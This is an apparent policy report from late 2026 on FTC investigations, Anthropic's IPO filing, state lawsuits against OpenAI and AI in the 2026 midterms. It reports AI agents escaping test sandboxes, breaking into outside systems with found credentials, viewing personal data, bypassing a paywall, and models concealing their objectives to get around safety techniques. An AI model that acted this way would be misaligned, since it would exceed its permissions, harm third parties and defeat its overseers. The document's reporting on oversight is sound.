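Ferguson is likely to prefer the deception theory. On the day he dissented in the Rytr case, he supported an action against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. Brinsa infers from the two cases that Ferguson objects to false claims about AI, not to the capability itself. State attorneys general were already using similar laws. On the day of the subpoenas, a group of them sued OpenAI over what it had told users about ChatGPT's safety.

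### What the FTC could do to a company that lost

FTC investigations can end in civil penalties, as Bot Mutiny says, citing ABC News. But a company's first violation of Section 5 normally carries none.

| Remedy | When the FTC can get it | Difficulty in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Order to change practices | After it wins a case before the agency, or in a settlement | The order must be specific |
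| Court injunction | When a company is breaking the law or is about to | The tests in question are over |
| Money for victims | After a company breaks an FTC rule, or after a final order if the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent | Careless testing is not obviously dishonest |
| Civil penalties | When a company breaks an existing order or knowingly breaks a rule, or knowingly does what the FTC has already condemned in a contested case | No earlier order covers escaped agents |

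Facebook, for example, paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for breaking an FTC order it had accepted in 2012. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have been under an FTC order in October 2026.

Until 2021 the FTC could recover money more easily by going straight to federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows injunctions, and asking the judge to make the company repay what it had taken. That year, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that section 13(b) does not authorize such payments. A lower court had ordered the payday lender in that case to pay $1.27 billion. The FTC told the Senate in April 2026 that it had relied on this power for the overwhelming majority of refunds in fraud cases over 40 years. It accepted that the Court had read the law correctly and said Congress could fix the problem with a new law.

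That request weakens Ferguson's claim that the government should try its existing powers before asking for new ones, because his agency had already told Congress that it lacked one of the main powers it needed. If the FTC proved that an AI company had sold subscriptions by making a false safety claim, it could not go straight to court to get customers refunds. It would first have to win an administrative order, then show a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company can agree to pay in a settlement, as DoNotPay did, but the FTC would have little power to force it to.

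An injunction would also be difficult to get, especially against Anthropic. By October Anthropic had cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, so it could argue that it was not about to repeat the conduct. OpenAI would have more trouble making that argument because another of its agents had reached the open internet in September.

Orders to change practices are the FTC's most useful remedy. They often last 20 years and can require outside security assessments, which resemble the audits in the White House accord but are backed by penalties. The orders must be precise. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a "reasonable" security program, because the order didn't specify what the laboratory had to do or stop doing. An order to keep agents under reasonable control could fail for the same reason. OpenAI could appeal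 such an order to the Eleventh Circuit, since a company may appeal in any circuit where it does business.

The FTC could also use an order to require the reporting that the Super Intelligence Force had only requested. According to Brinsa, Ferguson suggested in Austin that the agency's authority over companies that hide data breaches might reach AI developers. The FTC has no general rule that requires companies to report breaches, but it has treated concealment as a violation. Uber hid a 2016 breach for about a year while the agency was investigating the company over an earlier one. The FTC's revised settlement in 2018 required Uber to tell it about certain future breaches or face civil penalties. A similar settlement with OpenAI or Anthropic would bind only the company that signed it, and each violation could bring a civil penalty of more than $53,000 at the 2025 rate.

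## The October 26 demand for testimony from Anthropic executives

On Monday, October 26, 12 days after the FTC issued its document subpoenas, an agency spokesperson told Curi that the FTC had sent demands for Anthropic executives to testify in its consumer harm investigation. The spokesperson said people at other AI companies had also received demands, but did not name them or their companies. Curi's report does not name the Anthropic executives or give hearing dates for them.

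It is unclear whether any of the executives had testified, contested the demand or settled by early December. The FTC takes testimony in private, so an executive could testify without the public knowing. A formal challenge would normally be public, and the deadline to file one probably passed in mid-November.

### How FTC testimony works

The FTC's standing resolution on AI investigations covers testimony as well as documents, according to the New Hampshire Banking Department's *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services*. The agency can name the person it wants to question, or it can send the company a list of topics and let the company choose someone whose answers will bind it. A demand for "executives" sounds like a request for named people, but it could be either kind.

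At the hearing, FTC lawyers question the witness under oath while a stenographer records the answers. The witness can bring a lawyer, who may give private advice and object to questions, but the witness may refuse to answer only because of a legal right or privilege, such as the right against self-incrimination. If a witness refuses for any other reason, the FTC can ask a federal court to order an answer. Afterwards the witness reads the transcript and may correct it, giving a reason for each change.

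The FTC can use the transcript if it later sues. Under the federal rules of evidence, executives' statements about their work generally count as the company's own, so Anthropic could not easily disown them. The FTC can also sue individuals who took part in an unlawful practice or had the power to control it. An executive's interests may therefore differ from the company's, and some witnesses hire their own lawyers.

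Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified in July 2023 at a Senate subcommittee's public hearing on how to regulate AI.

| | FTC investigation | Congressional hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Private | Usually public |
| Questioners | Staff lawyers, for hours if necessary | Elected members, usually for a few minutes each |
| Attendance | Compulsory | Usually by invitation, though committees can issue subpoenas |
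| Oath | Always | If the committee wants one; lying can be a crime either way |
| Confidential legal advice | Protected | Committees claim the right to ask about it |
| Usual purpose | To decide whether to sue | To write laws or oversee the government |

An FTC lawyer could spend an hour asking an executive who was supposed to check that Claude's hacking tests were offline, while a senator with five minutes might ask whether AI is dangerous. The executive's answers to the FTC might still reach Congress, because the confidentiality rules do not let the agency withhold such material from congressional committees.

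Stalling might not help Anthropic much. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told the legal news service MLex in June that he would go to court to enforce a demand if he lacked the evidence for a lawsuit, and that he would sue without waiting for the answers if he had enough.

### The same day as the share offering

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. In it, the company said it had applied to list on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol ANT but left the share price blank. Curi described the offering as one of the largest in history.

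The timing of the demand may have been a coincidence, though it looks hostile. A company that first files confidentially, as Anthropic had, must publish its registration at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings where it pitches its shares to investors. Anthropic planned to start its roadshow in the week of November 9, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026), so it had to publish in late October. The FTC had its own schedule, and Curi's unnamed source had already said in mid-October that the agency planned to make top executives testify.

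Twelve days is still a short gap, because investigators usually want a company's documents before they question its executives, and Anthropic is unlikely to have finished answering a 50-page demand by then. The FTC could have sent the testimony demands early and scheduled the hearings for much later, which would be normal, but outsiders cannot tell without the hearing dates.

The publicity is harder to explain as routine, because the FTC publicly confirmed the demands to Anthropic on the day the company presented to investors. Securities law limits what a company can say publicly while it is selling shares, so Anthropic would have had trouble responding. But the FTC may simply have been answering a reporter's question about Anthropic.

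### What Anthropic told investors

In its S-1, Anthropic confirmed the FTC's October demand, which had previously been reported largely from unnamed sources. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the demand as seeking material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. The company warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Curi.

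The design changes could matter more to investors than a fine, which the FTC usually cannot impose for a first violation. An FTC order limiting what Claude's agents could do on live websites, for example, would affect a product Anthropic is trying to sell.

Anthropic also expected private lawsuits over harm caused by its agents. It told investors that the law had not settled whether an AI system is a product or a service. The distinction matters because the maker of a defective product can often be liable even if it was careful, whereas someone suing over a service usually has to prove negligence. The company added that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

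In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thought it might face enforcement that similar competitors would not. Anthropic did not name Trump or promise to change course, and it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy and supporting political groups.

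Shareholders can sue over a risk that a company failed to mention, so lawyers list nearly everything that could go wrong, and these warnings are not forecasts. Anthropic's list took up about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages and included human extinction. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported on October 2, before the subpoenas arrived, that the prospectus warned of lost revenue and damage to the company's reputation from government actions.

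The S-1 describes break-ins that Anthropic had already disclosed in July and September, although Almazora calls them "previously undisclosed". Some of the details appear to be new. An early version of a model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to take administrator control of an outsider's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. This appears to be the January case involving Claude Opus 4.6, about which Anthropic had previously said little. The personal data matters to the FTC because a person whose data was exposed is much easier to treat as a consumer than a company whose server was exposed.

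The FTC's lawyers could also ask about what Anthropic told investors. According to Nolan, the company said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well the models were aligned might decline.

On November 6, BNN Bloomberg carried a Reuters report that potential investors doubted whether Anthropic's roadshow could start on time for a November listing. Anthropic then circulated plans to sell 867 million shares at $70 to $80 each, worth up to $69.3 billion, but told bankers that the pricing information was inaccurate. Business Standard's *Anthropic retracts $69.3 bn IPO figures, says revised details to follow* (2026) reported the retraction on November 10, so the offering had no confirmed price two weeks after the filing. The headline on the Reuters report attributed the doubts to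 a wider backlash against AI, so the FTC's demands were at most one cause among several.

### Anthropic's earlier disputes with the administration

Anthropic had reasons to expect unfriendly treatment. Its main dispute with the administration began over military use of Claude, when the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon also labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", meaning it considered dependence on the company a danger to national security.

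Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely agreed with the company, Nolan reports, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. But in September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain label. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case.

The second major dispute was over export controls that barred users abroad from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) dates the order to June 12. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against it, according to Fortune (2026). Meanwhile, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth boasted that his department had kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever", and the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.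 By October, Anthropic was warning investors that the export controls could return.

In September, Trump mocked Amodei on Truth Social as a "perfect little angel". Anthropic told investors that its public positions had already attracted criticism from "influential political figures".

### Was Anthropic singled out?

Curi wrote that the administration's focus on Anthropic "appears to confirm" the company's warning about disproportionate scrutiny. The earlier disputes support this view, since a court found that other parts of the administration had retaliated against Anthropic. The FTC also has little independence from the White House. Ferguson helps lead the Super Intelligence Force and had publicly attacked AI companies that, like Anthropic, ask for regulation.

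The comparison with OpenAI also supports this. The FTC publicly confirmed testimony demands only for Anthropic, although OpenAI's agents caused the more serious break-in, its staff let testing continue after several warnings, and the company took four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. If the FTC were choosing witnesses by the seriousness of the incidents, it would want OpenAI's executives at least as much as Anthropic's.

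The FTC did not say that it had sent the demands for testimony only to Anthropic. OpenAI was the only other AI company known to have received a document subpoena, so some of the unnamed people at "other AI companies" may well work there. If they do, the FTC singled Anthropic out in its publicity but not in its investigation. The publicity would still hurt a company selling shares, but being singled out in the investigation would be a much more serious complaint.

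The FTC also had plenty of reason to question Anthropic about its models' behavior, whether or not it held a grudge against the company. Anthropic had admitted that its models broke into outside systems, and in October it reported the visa applications and the false murder tip. The day before the testimony demands became public, it disclosed that Claude had got around a paywall to collect voter counts for Georgia. The figures were public and described groups, not individual voters.

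The FTC's 2025 study of companion chatbots covered OpenAI but not Anthropic (MLex, *Google, Meta, OpenAI, others hit by US FTC investigative demand over chatbots*). The study is only weak evidence that the FTC hasn't singled out Anthropic, because it began five months before Trump told agencies to drop Anthropic and concerned chatbots for the general public.

Condon reports that several states also subpoenaed OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT's users, a few days after the company filed for a share offering. Because the subpoena came from state officials, it is weak evidence of the Trump administration's motives, but it shows that an investigation can coincide with a share offering without White House involvement.

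There is good evidence that the administration has treated Anthropic harshly, but little evidence that the FTC's investigation is part of that treatment. Anthropic's incidents are enough to explain the demands, but not the decision to publicize those demands that day.

The most useful missing evidence is a dated list of everyone who received a testimony demand. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a criminal case about alleged racial bias, the Supreme Court required defendants who claim selective prosecution to show that the government could have prosecuted similar people but did not. A claim against the FTC would not face exactly the same test, but a judge would probably ask first how the FTC treated OpenAI. Most of Anthropic's complaint would fail if OpenAI's executives received similar demands in the same weeks, but the FTC would need to explain why if it asked OpenAI only for documents.

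The FTC's internal records could help establish its motive by showing when the staff first proposed calling Anthropic's executives, whether anyone discussed the share offering, and whether the White House was involved. Asking the executives about test environments and promises to customers would fit a consumer protection case, while asking about Amodei's calls for regulation or Anthropic's political donations would suggest retaliation.

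Some of this could come out if Anthropic challenged the demands, since a judge who suspected retaliation could order the FTC to hand over records. OpenAI might answer the main question sooner, which is whether the FTC has also demanded testimony from its executives. If OpenAI goes ahead with its own share offering, it will have to publish a prospectus, and its lawyers will have the same reasons as Anthropic's to mention any such demand.

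## AI regulation in the 2026 midterm campaign and afterwards

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on November 3, eight days after the FTC confirmed its demands for testimony from Anthropic's executives. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, according to an Associated Press count cited in Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). Until the election, the White House and the FTC had led the federal response to the agent incidents. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena the AI companies and the officials who deal with them.

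Supporters of AI regulation treated the election result as a mandate. The incidents clearly changed what politicians said about AI in September, but there is little evidence that they changed anyone's vote, because voters who were angry about AI were mostly angry about data centers.

### From the break-ins to the campaign trail

*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) reported on June 22 that supporters and opponents of AI were spending tens of millions of dollars on the midterm races. The first disclosure came a month later, when OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

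The incidents entered the campaign mainly through AI industry leaders. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for more government oversight after the hacks, according to Colvin's *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026). Trump called the warnings a "HOAX" and said he was the only "guardrails" AI needed.

Democrats responded within days. Senator Jon Ossoff, seeking reelection in Georgia, told a rally that a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs", demand legislation from Congress and lead the world toward an AI treaty. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, gave a speech on AI risk on September 17. The next day Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies and "kill switches" for their systems. All three are possible presidential candidates in 2028,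 so they may have been addressing Democrats nationwide as much as voters in their own states.

Some writers on the left thought congressional Democrats were overreacting. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, asked why anyone should panic when the government could use existing laws. They also suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because of how much money they were spending, not because of safety concerns.

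The first argument doesn't account for how poorly the existing laws fit. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires an intent to break in, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. The second argument is harder to dismiss. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Was this the AI election?* (2026). A slowdown that also bound its competitors would let it spend less on the next model. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to investors who wanted growth, which gave it a financial reason to keep quiet about slowing down.

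Campaign advertisements often discussed AI but rarely runaway agents. Campaigns may not privately coordinate with outside groups, so they post suggested messages on public web pages. Hashim and colleagues found that the Democratic campaign committee's suggestions mentioned AI and data centers in almost half of the key House races. These suggestions focused on Republicans who had backed $80 billion in tax breaks for data center developers. One Montana advertisement did show a safety researcher, Paul Christiano, warning that AI might cause human extinction. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised the lawsuit he had filed against OpenAI before the company disclosed any break-ins.

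Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Michigan, went further than most and called AI the most important issue of the election. He wanted a cabinet-level agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence. But Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that he tied the issue to jobs and affordability. Other candidates had worked on AI for years before the incidents. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, ran for a House seat there, and Manny Rutinel ran in Colorado after sponsoring what Curi calls the country's first comprehensive AI bill.

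Neither Curi nor Hashim and colleagues describe an advertisement about the Hugging Face break-in, the visa applications or the false murder tip. A break-in at a company that hosts AI tools is harder to explain in a 30-second advertisement than electricity bills, which voters already get.

### Opinion before and after the disclosures

By early October, large majorities wanted more control over AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", according to the Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too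 fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

These polls were taken after the disclosures, so they can't show what the disclosures changed. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Democratic-aligned polling project Navigator Research, offers a better comparison. It found that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less.

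Opinion shifted by a modest six points over ten months. During that time Americans heard about data centers in their towns and the jobs that AI might take, as well as about escaped agents, so the poll does not show that the incidents caused the shift.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey taken closer to the events, from September 18 to 21. But AI executives had been warning of catastrophe the week before, so respondents may have been reacting to those warnings even if they had never heard of Hugging Face.

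Quinnipiac's results are also evidence that the incidents were not the main cause. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, observed that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Nobody had asked the agents in the summer's break-ins to do what they did, so the incidents were not the deliberate misuse that Americans feared more.

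Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about how serious AI's risks were than about whether to regulate it more. In YouGov's survey, 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. In Navigator's survey, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation.

Trump's dismissal of the warnings therefore put him at odds with many of his own voters. A Reuters/Ipsos poll published on October 7 found that most voters thought his administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). Two days later, the Super Intelligence Force declared incident reporting "not optional". The poll may have encouraged the declaration, but the force was also responding to a report it had just received from Anthropic.

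### The money on each side

Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, dominated spending on AI policy. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, including $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors. Public First, with significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to the tracker Tech Influence Watch (cited in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

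The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First took place in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future, the industry network, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry network did not get an opponent of regulation into the seat. The primary was held before the first incident was disclosed.

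Smaller AI safety groups joined in during the fall. Safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, had raised $11.7 million and ran advertisements against members of both parties over their positions on AI. These totals come from different counts that may overlap, so adding them could overstate the spending.

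The donors said they gave because they feared that industry money would frighten candidates into silence, as they believed cryptocurrency money had in 2024. This reason had little to do with the break-ins. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he got involved after watching Leading the Future raise money. Leading the Future replied that a regulation bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should be building a broad coalition. It had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans.

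The clearest effect on the industry's political spending was that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. Altman conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million when the election ended.

The two big networks put more than $50 million into nearly 50 races, according to Curi, but their television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI. Voters who saw them might not have known that the races had anything to do with AI, which also made it hard to learn anything from the networks' spending.

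### What the results show about AI

Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). The article summarizes a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, who thought Democrats had won a mandate to rein in AI developers and data centers.

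Few voters considered AI the most important issue, however. Hashim and colleagues report that less than 0.5% of people named AI or data centers in a New York Times/Siena poll where they could give any issue as the most important in deciding their vote. The economy came first, with 22%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in late October, 3% picked AI as the most important problem facing the country.

*AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports another poll that seems to contradict this, in which 56% of voters described AI and data centers as a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The different questions probably explain most of the gap. People who can name only one issue usually name the one that affects them most, whereas people asked about several can call them all important. Even in this poll, more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

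The argument after the election centered on NBC's exit poll, in which AI and data centers scored 23%. Adam Kovacevich, head of the industry lobbying group Chamber of Progress, pointed out that this was the lowest of the five issues in the poll. The technology writer Brian Merchant answered that 23% was "really high". His *A generative election* (2026) argues that voters see data centers, inequality and billionaires' campaign spending as parts of one problem. Both have a point, since an issue can rank last of five and still matter to almost a quarter of voters. But the question combined AI with data centers, so the result doesn't show whether voters were concerned about escaped agents.

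Data centers clearly decided some votes, because 41 local ballot measures were directly about them. Developers lost 40 of the 41. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown unseated Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers", and in Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after promising an immediate moratorium. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats in key races.

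The congressional results are a poor test of AI's influence because Democrats won almost everywhere. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate contest, which she lost. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Democrats won all six races in which Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that attacked Republicans' records on AI, spent money, but they also beat many Republicans that night without its help.

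A better comparison is between Republicans backed by the safety camp and those backed by industry money. If voters had been rewarding support for AI regulation, the first group should have done better. According to Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either side lost.

In a Los Angeles House race between two Democrats, Angela Gonzales-Torres defeated the incumbent, Jimmy Gomez, after attacking him for taking Leading the Future's support. The swing against Republicans cannot explain this result, but AI money may not have been decisive either, because she also ran to his left on other issues. Her criticism was about his campaign funding, not whether OpenAI could contain its agents.

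Concerns about jobs and child safety were also separate from agents leaving their sandboxes. El-Sayed worried that AI would take people's jobs, and several states accused ChatGPT of harming children.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. There is even less evidence that the agent incidents affected the result, since only the timing connects them to it. A pollster could test for an effect by asking voters whether they had heard of the break-ins, then comparing the votes of those who had and those who had not, after allowing for party. The incidents probably had some indirect effect, because they prompted the executives' warnings, which gave Democrats another reason to call Trump careless. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

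### Three state cases against OpenAI

State attorneys general used the incidents more directly than the campaigns did. On September 28, Uthmeier asked a Florida court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, alleging that its safety measures were inadequate. He cited Axios's report that companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential security incidents, according to Walker.

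That number is weak evidence for an injunction because it came from anonymous sources and included failed attempts. Florida would do better to describe a few incidents to a judge in detail and give some reason to expect another that would affect people in the state.

Eight other states sued OpenAI on October 14, the day the FTC issued its subpoenas, but their case has almost nothing to do with agents. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

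California's suit is about the agents themselves. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on November 16 against the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

If Bonta has described the admission accurately, the figure is more reliable than Axios's total, since it comes from the company. But it is hard to interpret, because "lost control" could cover both the attack on Hugging Face and an agent's brief visit to a public chatbot. The complaint mentions attacks on "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information", apparently a reference to Australia's Medicare portal. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records there.

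Bonta argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that the models went "rogue". He says OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and he blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI's own chronology lists warnings that the company missed, which supports much of his argument.

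The caption of the complaint cites two laws, both much older than SB 53:

- **The Unfair Competition Law** prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.
- **Public nuisance law** lets the state ask a court to end a condition that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. Here the nuisance would be OpenAI's way of testing its models.

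California has an advantage over the FTC because it can seek civil penalties for a first violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The maximum is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each incident counted as one, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000 for eighty incidents, a trivial amount for a company of its size. The penalty could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement that reached a customer. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants, which the trial judge had counted individually.

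The nuisance claim is harder to support. California has won such cases before, notably against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes. But lead paint was in a great many houses, while OpenAI's agents broke into a limited number of systems. Bonta argues that a future loss of control could put any product that relies on a computer system or internet connection at risk. A court would have to decide whether a risk that broad is specific enough to count as a nuisance. It would also consider whether OpenAI had already removed the risk by cutting its training runs off from the live internet.

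Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and would not describe every incident it knew about. OpenAI had not commented when CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) was published. A company has some reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws in other organizations' systems, but that would not justify withholding a bare list of incidents. The lawsuit gives California a stronger way to get such a list, because each side in a civil case can demand evidence from the other.

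On the day California sued OpenAI, the company agreed to let outside evaluators work inside its offices, according to *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026). Such an arrangement normally takes more than a day to negotiate, so the lawsuit probably did not cause it, although Bonta's investigation may have contributed to the agreement.

### Standards, a ban or a slower pace

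Members of Congress and AI executives proposed very different remedies. The table draws on CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) for the senators' letter and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) for the two bans. Amodei set out his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The last column is an estimate of how each proposal would have affected the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

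| Proposal | What it would require | Effect on a test like OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from Senators Cantwell and Rounds, October 13 | Federal safety standards, including for test environments; testing by the government and independent groups | Would set standards for the sandbox itself |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | A ban on superintelligent AI and on systems with listed "precursor" traits; a pause in advanced AI development; a Department of Artificial Intelligence | The pause would probably prevent the test |
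| Casar's narrower ban, November | A ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI | Little, since the agents were hacking and not building models |
| Amodei's plan, November | Risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies; government power to block risky training; a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Evaluators might have objected to restarting the test |

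None of these proposals had become law by early December. The letter from Senators Maria Cantwell (D-Washington) and Mike Rounds (R-South Dakota) does the most to address what had gone wrong. The senators wanted standards for the places where companies train, test and use their models, including protections against agents that escape or exceed their permissions. Unlike Trump's June order, the letter covers the stage at which the agents escaped.

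They addressed the letter to Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. They wanted the Commerce Department's testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to lead the work on standards. The center, the Energy Department and the national laboratories would test models for dangerous skills and for attempts to escape. Universities and other qualified evaluators could also test them.

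The case for independent testing rests partly on testimony by METR's president, Chris Painter. He told Congress in September that METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. The company controls who sees its unreleased models, and nondisclosure agreements limit what evaluators may publish. Painter also testified that companies depend on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, because agents are too fast and too numerous for people to supervise.

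The two senators' letter matters mainly because of who signed it. It shows that a Republican senator would support federal standards for AI testing, and the other signer, Cantwell, was in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee if Democrats won. The letter cannot compel anyone to act. Without a new law, the administration could write standards and offer tests but would struggle to make developers accept them.

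Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Casar want to stop the most dangerous work rather than make it safer. The argument for their bill is that a company that cannot keep today's agents in a sandbox should not build something far more capable. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) calls the bill a radical position but one that is gaining traction.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists. If Congress defines the listed precursor traits broadly, the bill could outlaw models that millions of people use at work, but developers could avoid a narrow definition by changing how they train their models. Trump's objection to any pause, that American law would not bind laboratories in China, also applies to the bill.

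Casar's narrower ban avoids some of this by covering only a single activity. In November he called it a priority for the next Congress. Its supporters fear that once AI systems design their own successors, progress could become too fast for people to check. Congress would also have to define that activity carefully, because developers already use AI to write code and run experiments. Banning all such help would shut down much of ordinary AI research, but a ban on only fully automatic development might never apply.

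Congress could start by finding out how much of the work of developing new models AI already does. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI for this work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

Amodei also worries about AI that builds AI, but he opposes a general pause. Under his plan, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In September, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed his call for a slowdown.

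David Sacks, a Trump adviser, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry has bent regulation to serve itself. Ferguson had made much the same charge against AI companies in September.

The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Risk assessments and resident evaluators would burden a small company more than they would Anthropic, and a government that can block risky training could keep newcomers out. But the waiting period would mainly delay whichever company had the strongest model, giving its competitors 60 to 90 days to catch up, so a company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to suggest it. Congress could address the rest of Sacks's objection by exempting small developers, whom California and New York exempt from their fines.

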